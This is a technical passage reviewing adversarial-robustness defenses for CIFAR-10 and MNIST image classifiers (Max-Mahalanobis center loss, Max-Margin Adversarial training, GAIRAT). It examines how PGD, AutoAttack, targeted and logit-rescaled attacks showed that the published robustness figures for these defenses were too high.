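where z is the picture's feature vector and μ_y the center of its class. The loss only pulls. The pushing apart happens before training, when the defender places the centers at equal distances from the origin, with the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Three centers form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments each of the ten centers was 10 units from the origin, which puts any two of them 14.9 units apart.

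Pang and colleagues started from the idea that robust learning needs more training pictures than ordinary learning. They couldn't add pictures, so they packed each class's features densely, hoping to give every picture enough neighbors to learn from. Cross-entropy doesn't produce this dense packing, because it keeps falling as features move outward. The new loss reaches zero when features are at their class's center, so minimizing it doesn't keep enlarging them. But it still depends only on the features of the training pictures, so it doesn't limit how steeply features can change between those pictures.

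In the first tests, a 32-layer network trained with this loss kept 24.8% accuracy at 8/255 under 50 steps of untargeted PGD, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy training. A 110-layer network kept 31.4%. Pang and colleagues used adaptive attacks on their own networks. The untargeted attack maximized the distance between an input's features and the center of its class, and the targeted attack minimized the distance to the center of a target class.

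The untargeted version can fail even with two classes. Suppose the class centers are at −10 and 10 on a line, and an image's feature starts at 10. Moving the feature to 25 puts it 15 units from its own center but leaves the label unchanged. Moving it to −1 puts it only 11 units away, but the network misclassifies the image because the other center is now closer. An attacker who maximizes the distance from the image's own center would therefore choose 25 over −1.

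To check for gradient masking, Pang and colleagues ran the output-only attack SPSA. As they gave it more samples per gradient estimate, accuracy on the 32-layer network fell from 57% to 37%, toward the PGD result. They took this as evidence that the robustness was real. But SPSA was maximizing the same distance as PGD, so both attacks could overestimate the network's robustness even if their results were similar.

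### Choosing a loss for the attack

Tramèr and colleagues chose this defense to represent the many that replace cross-entropy in training. With such defenses, they usually first suspect that attacks based on cross-entropy are now poorly suited to the network. So they looked at the logits and found the largest near 0 and the others near −200.

The geometry explains these values if the logits are negative squared distances to the centers. A picture at its own center has a squared distance of 0 to that center and 222 to each of the others, so the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero in single precision.

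Tramèr and colleagues had seen similar logits in defensive distillation, where dividing them by a large constant was enough to break the defense. Here, the same rescaling lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They considered even this small drop worrying, since rescaling the logits shouldn't help an attack on a robust network. They don't say which network or attack gave the 24%, but it is close to the 24.8% that Pang and colleagues reported for their 32-layer network.

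They don't explain why rescaling wasn't enough, but the arrangement of the centers may be the reason. When a picture's features are at its own class center, all nine rival centers are equally far away, so cross-entropy pulls the features toward all nine equally, and the net pull is toward the origin. The features would have to travel 10 units in that direction before the label could change, but only 7.45 units straight toward a single rival.

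Tramèr and colleagues then set aside the logits and looked at how the network actually decides. It returns the class whose center is nearest to the features, so the attacker should bring the features close to a wrong center. They minimized

‖g(x) − μᵢ‖²,

where g(x) is the feature vector of the perturbed picture, for each wrong class i in turn. If this distance falls below half the gap between the centers, the prediction must be wrong. At ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

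Tramèr and colleagues incorrectly say that the original evaluation contained no analysis of adaptive attacks. Their loss is the same as Pang and colleagues' targeted loss, apart from a factor of ½ that doesn't affect the direction of a PGD step. The known difference is that Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class. The number of steps may also have differed, but they don't report it.

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defenses they had broken. All but one team, which the paper doesn't name, acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues say the underlying techniques are unproven without a strong adaptive evaluation, but not worthless.

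### Two different ways for PGD to fail

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on networks from both defenses at 8/255:

| Network | Unperturbed pictures | APGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | 89.16% | 8.16% | 0.28% | 32.32% |
| Max-Mahalanobis | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | 80.89% | 57.07% | 43.48% | 55.0% |

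Neither defense kept any useful robustness without adversarial training. With the Max-Mahalanobis defense, if an image's features start at their class center, an attacker has to move them at least 7.45 units to change the label. An input perturbation of 8/255, or about 0.031, was enough to do this, so the map from inputs to features stretched that perturbation by a factor of at least 237.

The published figures were too high for different reasons. Croce and Hein also attacked these networks with ordinary PGD, using 100 steps, five restarts and several step sizes, on both cross-entropy and the logit margin:

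| Network | Attack loss | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | Cross-entropy | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% |
| Prototype conformity | Logit margin | 18.27% | 14.75% | 4.42% |
| Max-Mahalanobis | Cross-entropy | 85.72% | 85.73% | 85.67% |
| Max-Mahalanobis | Logit margin | 1.88% | 0.54% | 1.42% |
| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | Cross-entropy | 56.02% | 56.04% | 56.22% |
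| Max-Mahalanobis with adversarial training | Logit margin | 44.40% | 44.41% | 45.83% |

For the prototype conformity network, changing the attack loss hardly mattered, but changing the step size did, and the best step was 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that where such large steps work best, the loss surface is unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps and PGD acts more like an informed random search. The adaptive attack in the original paper achieved so little because it changed only the loss.

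The Max-Mahalanobis network showed the opposite pattern. PGD on the logit margin worked at every step size tested, while PGD on cross-entropy failed at all of them. Tramèr and colleagues had left it as an exercise for the reader whether PGD on the logit margin could bring this defense's accuracy under attack close to 0%, and the table shows that it can.

### What was left beyond adversarial training

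The 43.48% in the AutoAttack table is real robustness as far as anyone has shown, but adversarial training alone might have produced it. To find out what the center loss added, one needs two networks that differ only in the loss. Pang and colleagues trained such pairs, all with 32 layers and with ten-step PGD at 8/255 during training. These are their accuracies under 50 steps of untargeted PGD:

| PGD in training | Training loss | Unperturbed pictures | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
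|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Targeted | Max-Mahalanobis | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted | Max-Mahalanobis | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

In the first pair, the center loss appears to add 5.7 points at 8/255 and 29.1 at 16/255. The second gain is hard to believe because doubling the limit lowered accuracy by 31.8 points for the cross-entropy network but only 8.4 for the network with the center loss, which is a warning sign of masking.

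In the second pair, the gain at 8/255 is only 1.1 points, and AutoAttack lowered the 55.0% to 43.48%. Croce and Hein didn't test the cross-entropy network in the pair, which would have to lose 10.4 points under AutoAttack to fall to the same accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost 3.0 points in the same re-test, so the center loss more likely reduced robustness than increased it. But that network is much larger and its original evaluation was different, so this is a guess. Running AutoAttack on both 32-layer networks would settle it. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

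There is no such matched pair for the prototype conformity loss. The paper compared its adversarially trained networks with those of Mądry and colleagues, but the training data differed. Its networks were trained on both unperturbed and perturbed images, with ε drawn between 0.01 and 0.05, while Mądry and colleagues used only perturbed images and a single ε. Any difference between the networks could therefore come from the training images instead of the loss.

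The best remaining evidence for a gain comes from a minimum-norm attack. Pang and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack in l2 with a loss that compares the distances to two centers, which avoids the flaw in their untargeted PGD. Without adversarial training, the average perturbation was 0.07 for cross-entropy and 0.17 for the center loss. The averages were 0.68 and 0.73 with untargeted adversarial training, and 0.63 and 0.85 with targeted adversarial training. These figures are upper bounds on the margin, so they can't prove that it grew. But the center loss looks much weaker here than it did under PGD, because even its upper bound of 0.17 without adversarial training is about a quarter of what the same attack measured for adversarial training with cross-entropy.

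## Did Max-Margin Adversarial training keep its gains?

Max-Margin Adversarial training, or MMA, uses points on the decision boundary, unlike the center loss, which works on features, and Elsayed and colleagues' loss, which works on a gradient taken at the picture. The trainer attacks each correctly classified picture to find the closest point on the boundary, then changes the weights to move the boundary away from the picture at that point. Ding and colleagues, who developed MMA, reported that it matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit and beat it on average over many limits.

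### The objective

MMA needs a threshold, d_max. A correctly classified picture with margin d adds

max(0, d_max − d)

to the loss, and a misclassified picture adds ordinary cross-entropy. With d_max = 12/255, a margin of 9/255 adds 3/255, and a margin of 13/255 adds nothing.

MMA's loss is a sum, so MMA enlarges the average margin up to the threshold, while a support vector machine enlarges the smallest margin. MMA also doesn't target a particular ε. A larger average margin can come with lower robust accuracy at a particular ε, as the earlier comparison of two networks on four pictures showed, so a fair test of MMA has to cover several values of ε.

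### Pushing the boundary back at its nearest point

Let ℓ(δ) be the highest rival logit minus the true class's logit at x + δ. This is the negative of the logit margin, so it is negative when the prediction is correct and zero at the decision boundary. The margin is the length of δ*, the shortest perturbation that brings ℓ to zero.

The goal of training is to lengthen δ*, but δ* changes whenever the weights do, and there is no formula for how it changes. Ding and colleagues prove that it is enough to hold δ* fixed and lower ℓ there.

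The reason is easiest to see if δ* is unique. Then ℓ is negative everywhere within the old margin except at δ*, where it is zero. A small enough weight change that lowers ℓ at δ* makes it negative there and keeps it negative at all the other points. Every point within the old margin is then correctly classified, so the new margin must be larger.

For smooth networks and norms, they also derive how fast the margin grows. In the l2 norm, it grows at the rate at which ℓ falls at δ*, divided by the norm of ℓ's input gradient there. (The paper's formula lacks a minus sign.) For the linear classifier, this gives a growth of 0.2 when b rises by 1, the same as Atzmon and colleagues' formula.

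This update avoids the flaw in Elsayed and colleagues' method, whose frozen denominator rewarded larger logits. At the boundary, the true class and the competing class have equal logits, so multiplying all logits by 1.1 leaves ℓ at zero and gives no training benefit.

For ReLU networks and the l-infinity norm, which aren't smooth, the paper proves only that some direction of weight change lowers ℓ at δ* and increases the margin. The theory also assumes that the trainer knows δ* exactly. If two boundary points are equally close, pushing one back leaves the margin unchanged. If the attack returns a point on a more distant part of the boundary, the trainer may push back the wrong part.

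### What a fixed ε does instead

The same analysis showed that adversarial training raises an upper bound on margins smaller than ε and a lower bound on margins larger than ε. A one-dimensional example, in units of 1/255, shows what can go wrong when ε exceeds the margin.

Let ℓ(δ) = δ − 3, so the margin is 3, and let ε = 5, where ℓ is 2. An update that lowers ℓ(5) from 2 to 1 can either raise or lower the margin. The margin rises to 4 if the new function is δ − 4, but falls to 2.5 if it is 0.4δ − 1. In both cases, the distance at which ℓ reaches its old value of 2 grows, from 5 to 6 for the first function and to 7.5 for the second. This distance is only an upper bound on the margin, so it can grow while the margin shrinks.

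When ε is smaller than the margin, adversarial training increases a lower bound on the margin. With the same starting function and ε = 1, ℓ at 1 is −2, and the distance at which ℓ reaches −2 can only grow. This is better because the margin has to stay above that distance, but the margin can still shrink. If the new function is 3δ − 6, the lower bound grows from 1 to 1.33 while the margin falls from 3 to 2. The theorem guarantees that the margin won't shrink only when ε equals the margin.

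Ding and colleagues predicted from this that training with a large ε would work better if ε started small and grew, since it would then stay below more of the margins early on. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at a fixed 24/255 gave 10.90% accuracy on unperturbed images, about the same as guessing. When they raised ε from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, accuracy was 58.36% on unperturbed images and 41.13% under attack at 8/255. The result fits the theory, although a gradual start could also help for other reasons, such as giving the network time to learn the classes before the attacks become strong.

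They also tracked l2 margins on 500 training pictures, using 1,000 steps of DDN. At the end of training, 37.8% of the pictures had margins below 0.05 with adversarial training at ε = 2.5, compared with 20.4% with MMA at a threshold of 3. They conclude that adversarial training "gives up" on hard pictures. But a misclassified picture has margin zero, and these two networks misclassified 34.8% and 17.9% of test pictures, respectively. Most of the difference in margins may therefore reflect a difference in ordinary accuracy, caused by an ε that was too large for CIFAR-10.

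### From the theorem to a training method

Three changes separate the method in practice from the objective above. One concerns the loss. The highest rival can switch from one class to another during training, and each switch makes the gradient of ℓ jump. MMA therefore uses the soft logit margin loss, which blends all the rivals:

s = log Σⱼ≠y e^(zⱼ) − z_y.

The quantity s is never smaller than ℓ, and with K classes it exceeds ℓ by at most log(K − 1), or about 2.2 for ten classes. Suppose a picture's true logit is 5 and all nine rivals are at 4. The prediction is right and ℓ is −1, but s is about 1.2, so the picture is past the soft boundary. The soft boundary is never farther from a picture than the real one, so the distance to it is a lower bound on the margin.

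Cross-entropy equals log(1 + eˢ), so its gradient points in the same direction as that of s, and the trainer can use it instead at the boundary point. The vanishing gradient described earlier doesn't arise there, because s is zero on the soft boundary and the network gives the true class a probability of exactly one half. But the substitution drops the factor that converts a change in loss into a change in distance, so pictures where the logits change steeply at the boundary get more weight than under the average-margin objective.

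The trainer also needs δ*. Ding and colleagues approximate it with AN-PGD, short for adaptive-norm PGD, which works as follows:

1. Run PGD with a limit equal to the margin found for this picture in the previous epoch.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and check whether the network mislabels the picture.
3. If it does, search inward along that direction for the point where s is zero. If it doesn't, search outward, up to 1.05 times d_max.

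In the linear example with an l-infinity limit of 2, PGD returns (−2, −2), where the score is −4. The inward search then stops at (−1.43, −1.43), the nearest point on the boundary. On CIFAR-10, training uses ten PGD steps and ten bisection steps. Other minimum-norm attacks could replace AN-PGD, and Ding and colleagues regard training on DDN examples, as Rony and colleagues did, as a special case of MMA.

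AN-PGD can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary, since bisection corrects a perturbation's length but not its direction. Overestimates matter more in training than in measurement because the trainer omits an image's boundary term from the loss if the search finds no boundary point closer than d_max. The loss can therefore leave out this term even when the image has an adversarial example close by.

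Ding and colleagues made the third change because of this danger. When they trained on only the boundary points and misclassified pictures, the loss became very flat around the pictures, and PGD had trouble finding δ*. They saw this by plotting the loss along the path from a picture to a failed PGD perturbation. To make the loss less flat, they added ordinary cross-entropy on all the unperturbed pictures, weighting it one third and the MMA loss two thirds.

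With the added term, accuracy on unperturbed pictures fell from 86.11% to 84.36%, and average robust accuracy rose from 21.14% to 22.51%. This seems odd, since the term adds training on unperturbed pictures. The paper's explanation is that the steeper surface led to stronger adversarial examples for training.

### The original test

Ding and colleagues evaluated their networks more thoroughly than most defenders. They ran 100-step PGD ten times on each of their 32 networks for l-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10, five times with cross-entropy and five times with a loss nearly the same as the logit margin. They then tested each network on the adversarial examples from all 32. This gave 10 direct attacks and 310 transfer attacks per picture on each network. They counted a picture as robust only if all 320 attacks failed.

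The table shows some of the results. The number after "MMA" is d_max in units of 1/255, and the number after "PGD" is the ε of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, a 28-layer wide ResNet. The last column averages robust accuracy over eight limits from 4/255 to 32/255.

| Network | Unperturbed | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% | 20.03% |
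| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% | 23.21% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% | 19.15% |
| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 16.55% | 3.25% | 21.65% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% | 22.51% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 68.01% | 44.68% | 12.15% | 1.95% | 19.73% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% | 23.65% |

MMA-32 and PGD-8 classified unperturbed pictures about equally well, but MMA-32's average was 2.5 points higher. PGD-16's average was higher still, but it lost more than 15 points on unperturbed pictures. MMA also depended less on its threshold. Its accuracy on unperturbed pictures stayed between 84% and 89% for all three thresholds, even though almost no picture can be safe at a distance of 32/255. Ding and colleagues therefore recommended MMA when the size of the attack is unknown.

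TRADES had a higher average than MMA, so the table doesn't support a claim that MMA was the best method over many limits. MMA-32 led TRADES by at most two points from 16/255 upward and trailed it by about six points at 4/255 and 8/255. However, TRADES had the advantage of a larger network.

### A warning in the transfer attacks

Direct attacks on an MMA network were much less reliable than direct attacks on an adversarially trained one. These are robust accuracies under the ten direct attacks alone and under all 320:

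| Limit | MMA-32, direct | MMA-32, all | PGD-8, direct | PGD-8, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.20% | 47.18% | 46.49% | 46.47% |
| 16/255 | 30.01% | 18.91% | 12.37% | 12.33% |
| 24/255 | 16.66% | 4.77% | 1.58% | 1.56% |

At a perturbation limit of 16/255, direct PGD failed to find adversarial examples for at least 11% of the test images, but examples transferred from other networks succeeded on those images. Averaged over the eight perturbation limits, MMA-32 led PGD-8 by 10.6 points under direct attacks, but by only 2.5 points once transfer attacks were included.

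Transfer attacks at 8/255 lowered robust accuracy more at higher thresholds, by 0.20 points for MMA-12, 1.85 for MMA-20 and 3.02 for MMA-32. Without the added cross-entropy term on unperturbed images, the drop at the largest threshold was 7.39 points, so the term reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

Ding and colleagues reported these gaps but thought they were probably not due to gradient masking. Their main reason was that on the first 100 test images, SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs, found no adversarial example where PGD had failed.

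### AutoAttack changes the order

Croce and Hein tested MMA-32 at 8/255. Here are the results for the individual attacks, next to those for Mądry and colleagues' network:

| Attack | MMA-32 | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 50.12% | 44.75% |
| APGD with DLR, untargeted | 50.26% | 46.03% |
| APGD with DLR, targeted | 41.74% | 44.28% |
| FAB, untargeted | 47.18% | 45.41% |
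| FAB, targeted | 42.47% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 55.53% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 41.44% | 44.04% |

MMA-32 looks more robust than the other network under every attack that accepts any wrong class, but less robust under both targeted attacks, which try each wrong class in turn. Switching from untargeted to targeted APGD with the DLR loss, which ignores the scale of the logits, lowered MMA-32's accuracy by 8.52 points and the other network's by 1.75. Of the 24 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein compared in this way at 8/255, only three had a larger drop, and all three had accuracy under AutoAttack more than 20 points below their published figures.

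The published figure for MMA-32 fell by much less, from 47.18% to 41.44%, because the transfer attacks had already exposed part of the weakness. If Ding and colleagues had reported only the results of their direct attacks, the drop would have been 8.8 points instead of 5.7.

Large logits explained the failure of Atzmon and colleagues' network, but they can't explain this one, and neither can a bad step size. Croce and Hein ran six versions of untargeted PGD and one of APGD, each with three losses, and all 21 combinations left MMA-32 with an accuracy between 49.3% and 51.7%. An evaluator who varied the loss, step size and momentum would have seen almost the same accuracy each time and could reasonably have trusted it.

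To see how targeting can matter so much, suppose an attacker can change one pixel by an amount t between −1 and 1. The true class's logit exceeds class A's by 3 − 2t and class B's by 5 + 6t. At t = 0, the margin over A is smaller, so an untargeted attack on the logit margin raises t. At t = 1 the true class still leads A by 1, so the attack fails. An attacker who targets B lowers t instead, and at t = −1 B's logit exceeds the true class's by 1.

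Cross-entropy doesn't help, because at t = 0 it gives A about 7.4 times as much weight as B. This outweighs B's steeper slope, so the attack again raises t. Random restarts could help if they began near B, but random noise usually changes the logits much less than an attack does, so most restarts would move toward A too.

Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe another way an attack on the logit margin can fail. The loss is the difference between two logits, and if one logit's gradient is much larger than the other's, it largely determines the direction of the attack. Their attack first explores the two terms separately. Six of the 17 defenses they studied had this weakness, and the new attack lowered robust accuracy by about 2% more than the best single attack they had tried. For MMA-32, a dominant gradient from the true class's logit is an unlikely explanation, because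 all nine targeted runs would then start in nearly the same direction as the untargeted one. A dominant gradient from a rival class's logit is possible.

Nobody has shown why targeted attacks matter so much more for evaluating MMA-32 than for evaluating Mądry and colleagues' network. AN-PGD is untargeted, so training may push back the decision boundary only for the rival classes that an untargeted search finds. But ordinary adversarial training also uses untargeted PGD. The high d_max threshold may explain the difference, since the transfer gap grew with d_max, but that is a guess. Running targeted attacks on MMA-12 and MMA-20, or using a targeted search during training, would test these explanations.

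### Why SPSA could not reveal the weakness

SPSA estimates the gradient by making small random changes to the picture and comparing the network's outputs. This helps when the network's computed gradient is zero or wrong but its outputs still show which way the loss rises. Ding and colleagues used 2,048 samples for each estimate.

In the example with rivals A and B, the computed gradient is right, but it leads to A. SPSA would estimate the same gradient, raise t and fail in the same way. Aiming SPSA at each wrong class might have revealed the weakness, but Ding and colleagues don't report trying this.

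SPSA found nothing new mainly because it was too weak or aimed at the wrong classes, not because its sample was small. AutoAttack found adversarial examples on at least 5.7% of the test pictures that had survived the original 320 attacks. An attack of that strength would have had less than a 1% chance of finding nothing new on 100 randomly chosen pictures.

Square Attack, which also uses only the model's outputs, left MMA-32 with 55.53% accuracy, more than five points higher than under APGD with cross-entropy. The re-test therefore also lacked the usual sign of gradient masking, which is a gradient-free attack succeeding more often than a gradient-based one. In the original evaluation, only the transfer attacks indicated a problem, perhaps because an example made for another network can land near a wrong class that the direct attack would have ignored.

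### The l2 and MNIST results

Against l2 attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 66.09% with AutoAttack, close to the published 66.18%. The targeted version of the DLR attack lowered accuracy by only 0.44 points more than the untargeted version.

That network was trained with a threshold of 1, the smallest of the three that Ding and colleagues used in l2. Transfer attacks had lowered its robust accuracy by 0.01 points at this limit, so there was little reason to expect a large drop. Transfer attacks lowered the robust accuracy of the network trained with a threshold of 3 by 4.2 points at ε = 2. The l2 result is therefore weak evidence about networks trained with larger thresholds.

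MMA's reported robust accuracy can also be accurate without being a gain over standard adversarial training. In the original test at 0.5, adversarial training with ε = 1 had 66.69% robust accuracy, slightly more than the MMA network, but was almost five points less accurate on unperturbed images. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 had 65.61% robust accuracy and was about a point more accurate than MMA on unperturbed images.

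On MNIST, with a perturbation size of 0.3, AutoAttack lowered MMA's robust accuracy from 92.59% to 91.40%. Square Attack alone lowered it to 91.42%, while the three gradient-based attacks left it between 94% and 96%. MMA was still more accurate under AutoAttack than Mądry and colleagues' network, which had 88.50%.

MMA kept this lead, but a margin method may not be necessary to get it. Mądry and colleagues trained at ε = 0.3, while MMA used a threshold of 0.45. When Ding and colleagues gradually raised ε to 0.45 in adversarial training, robust accuracy was 93.29% against attacks at ε = 0.3 and 87.28% at 0.4, compared with 92.59% and 85.24% for MMA. They concluded that on MNIST, finding a separate distance for each image brought no extra benefit. Croce and Hein didn't test the network trained with a growing ε, so we don't know how it compares with MMA under AutoAttack.

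### The claim about many limits

MMA-32 scored 41.44% under AutoAttack, below the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network, but that network is much larger. PGD-8 is a better comparison because it shares MMA-32's architecture and training schedule. PGD-8 scored 46.47% in the original test, so it would have to lose more than five points under AutoAttack to fall below MMA-32. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only 0.64 points between the two tests, so MMA-32 is probably less robust than PGD-8 at this limit.

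However, MMA's main claim was about the average over many limits, so a loss at 8/255 doesn't refute it. In their appendix, Croce and Hein re-test some other defenses at less common limits, but they test MMA only at the same three (8/255, 0.5 in l2 and 0.3 on MNIST). Most of the evidence on MMA at other limits comes from the original attacks.

MMA-32's higher average came from the larger perturbation limits. It scored 3.2 points below Mądry and colleagues' network at 4/255 but 5.0 to 6.8 points above it from 12/255 to 20/255. In that range, direct PGD on MMA-32 missed many adversarial examples that only the transfer attacks found. Targeted attacks would probably find more. MMA-32 led by 2.8 points on average. At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points more than the other network's, and an extra drop about half that size at the other limits would erase the lead.

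*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) introduced DyART, which Brooks and colleagues describe as inspired by MMA, and tested both methods on CIFAR-10 at five perturbation limits up to 16/255. DyART had the highest robust accuracy at three of the limits, so MMA was best at no more than two. At 16/255, MMA had 13.78% robust accuracy, compared with 18.91% for MMA-32 in the original test, but the two results came from different networks.

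A more direct test of whether MMA enlarges the average margin is to measure distances. Ding and colleagues did so in l2 with the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, counting misclassified pictures as zero. The numbers in the network names are now l2 distances:

| Network | Unperturbed | Mean distance | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-0.5 | 89.2% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.21 |
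| PGD-1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 1.62 |
| PGD-1.5 | 76.0% | 1.11 | 0.04 | 1.87 |
| PGD-2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 2.10 |
| MMA-1.0 | 88.4% | 0.85 | 0.32 | 1.27 |
| MMA-2.0 | 84.2% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| MMA-3.0 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 1.73 |

PGD-2.5, an adversarially trained network, has the largest mean distance but misclassifies a third of unperturbed pictures. MMA's advantage is a better trade-off between distance and accuracy on those pictures. MMA-3.0 nearly matches PGD-1.5's mean distance, and its accuracy is five points higher. But MMA-2.0 and PGD-1.0 are almost the same on both measures, so adversarial training with a well-chosen fixed ε did about as well.

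The 25th percentile distance tests the argument that MMA helps pictures with small margins. It is slightly lower for MMA-2.0 than for PGD-1.0, so on new pictures MMA didn't help the most vulnerable quarter more than a well-chosen fixed ε did. All these distances are upper bounds, and in l-infinity the bounds were looser for MMA than for adversarial training. A targeted minimum-norm attack on MMA-32 and PGD-8 would show whether MMA's gain across many limits is real.

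## Did weighting training examples by their margin help?

MMA gives each training picture its own perturbation size, while some other margin defenses keep the single ε of adversarial training and change how much each picture counts in the loss. The best known of these is geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, which gives more weight to pictures near the decision boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, reported that it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost six percentage points. Another group trained networks this way on CIFAR-10 and found them 8 to 12 points less robust under AutoAttack than networks with ordinary adversarial training.

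### Counting steps to the boundary

Adversarial training trains a network to give the same label throughout a region around each picture. Zhang and colleagues found that even large networks can't learn to do this for all the training pictures within 100 epochs. As training continues, PGD fails on a growing share of the pictures. These safe pictures eventually dominate the average loss, although the network has little left to learn from them. Zhang and colleagues blame this for robust overfitting, a fall in robust accuracy on test pictures late in adversarial training.

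Their remedy is to give the safe pictures less weight. The trainer runs K = 10 PGD steps on each picture, checks the predicted label before every step, and counts how often it is still right. This count, κ, normally equals the number of steps that PGD needs to change the prediction. It is zero if the network already gets the picture wrong. The weight is

w = ½ · (1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The trainer divides each weight by the sum over the batch and multiplies the picture's adversarial loss by the result. A very large λ makes all the weights equal, which gives ordinary adversarial training. For their main results, Zhang and colleagues used λ = 0 and kept the weights equal for the first 60 of 120 epochs, because distances to the boundary mean little before the network has learned the classes.

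Suppose a batch contains four pictures with counts of 2, 5, 8 and 10. Their weights are 0.998, 0.5, 0.0025 and 0.00005. After the division, the first picture has 66.5% of the total weight, the second 33.3%, the third 0.16% and the fourth 0.003%. Ordinary adversarial training would give each 25%, so GAIRAT practically removes the last two pictures from the batch.

### A step count is a poor measure of distance

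The number of PGD steps is a coarse measure of margin. For the linear classifier from earlier, each PGD step with an l-infinity size of 1 lowers the score by 7. A picture with a score of 7.5 has a margin of 1.07, and one with a score of 13.9 has a margin of 1.99. PGD needs two steps for both, so they get the same weight although the second is almost twice as far from the boundary.

The perturbation limit causes a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues treat κ times the step size as the approximate distance to the boundary. They trained with ε = 0.031 and steps of 0.007, so κ = 10 would correspond to a distance of 0.07, but PGD never goes farther than 0.031 from the original image. A pixel that moves the same way at every step reaches the limit on the fifth step, so higher counts reflect how long PGD searched inside the allowed region, not how far away the boundary was. Yet the weight changes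 fastest around a count of five, falling from 0.5 at five to 0.12 at six.

The highest count is also ambiguous, because the algorithm checks the label before each step but not after the last one. A picture that changes label on the tenth step therefore gets the same count as one that never does. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that some CIFAR-10 pictures with a count of 10 were vulnerable.

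They also showed that the count depends on the path the attack takes. On one picture, ordinary PGD almost stopped making progress after 14 steps and still hadn't changed the label after 50, while a version with momentum and a searched step size succeeded on the 15th step. The picture therefore looks very safe under ordinary PGD even though it is vulnerable. GAIRAT gets both its weights and its training examples from the same attack, so if PGD gets stuck on a vulnerable picture, the picture loses nearly all its weight and training has little chance to correct the weakness.

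### The attack that multiplies the logits

Zhang and colleagues tested wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD. At each network's best epoch under this attack, robust accuracy was 57.81% for GAIRAT and 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 53.76% and 46.73%. GAIRAT lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by only about one point.

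An appendix to the same paper contains a less favorable result. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the robust accuracy of smaller networks fell to around 40% with both GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and left it for future work.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj and colleagues then made one change to PGD, multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the cross-entropy loss. Rescaling doesn't change any predictions, so it can only affect how well the attack searches. All the networks they compared were trained only on CIFAR-10. One used friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD soon after the predicted label changes instead of looking for the highest loss.

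| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | The same attack, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The multiplication made the attack weaker on the first two networks and almost 10 points stronger on GAIRAT. An attacker can choose whichever version works better, so a fair comparison uses the lower figure in each row. GAIRAT then goes from seven points ahead to about three points behind.

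### Why multiplying helped here

Dividing the logits strengthened the attack on Atzmon and colleagues' network, whose logits were so far apart that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero. Cross-entropy also works poorly when the logits are close together, because the attack then tries to raise many wrong classes at once. The gradient weights each wrong class in proportion to e^z, where z is that class's logit, so a class that leads another by 0.3 gets only 1.35 times as much weight. Multiplying the logits by 10 increases the lead to 3 and the ratio to 20, so the attack concentrates on the wrong class with the highest logit.

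Raising the logits of many wrong classes can increase the cross-entropy loss without changing the predicted label. Suppose PGD can reach two points. At the first, all nine wrong classes have logits 0.1 below the true class. At the second, one wrong class is 0.5 above the true class and the other eight are 3 below it. Only the second point is an adversarial example, but the loss is 2.21 at the first point and 1.11 at the second, so PGD selects the first. If the logits are multiplied by 10, the losses become 1.46 and 5.01, and PGD selects the second.

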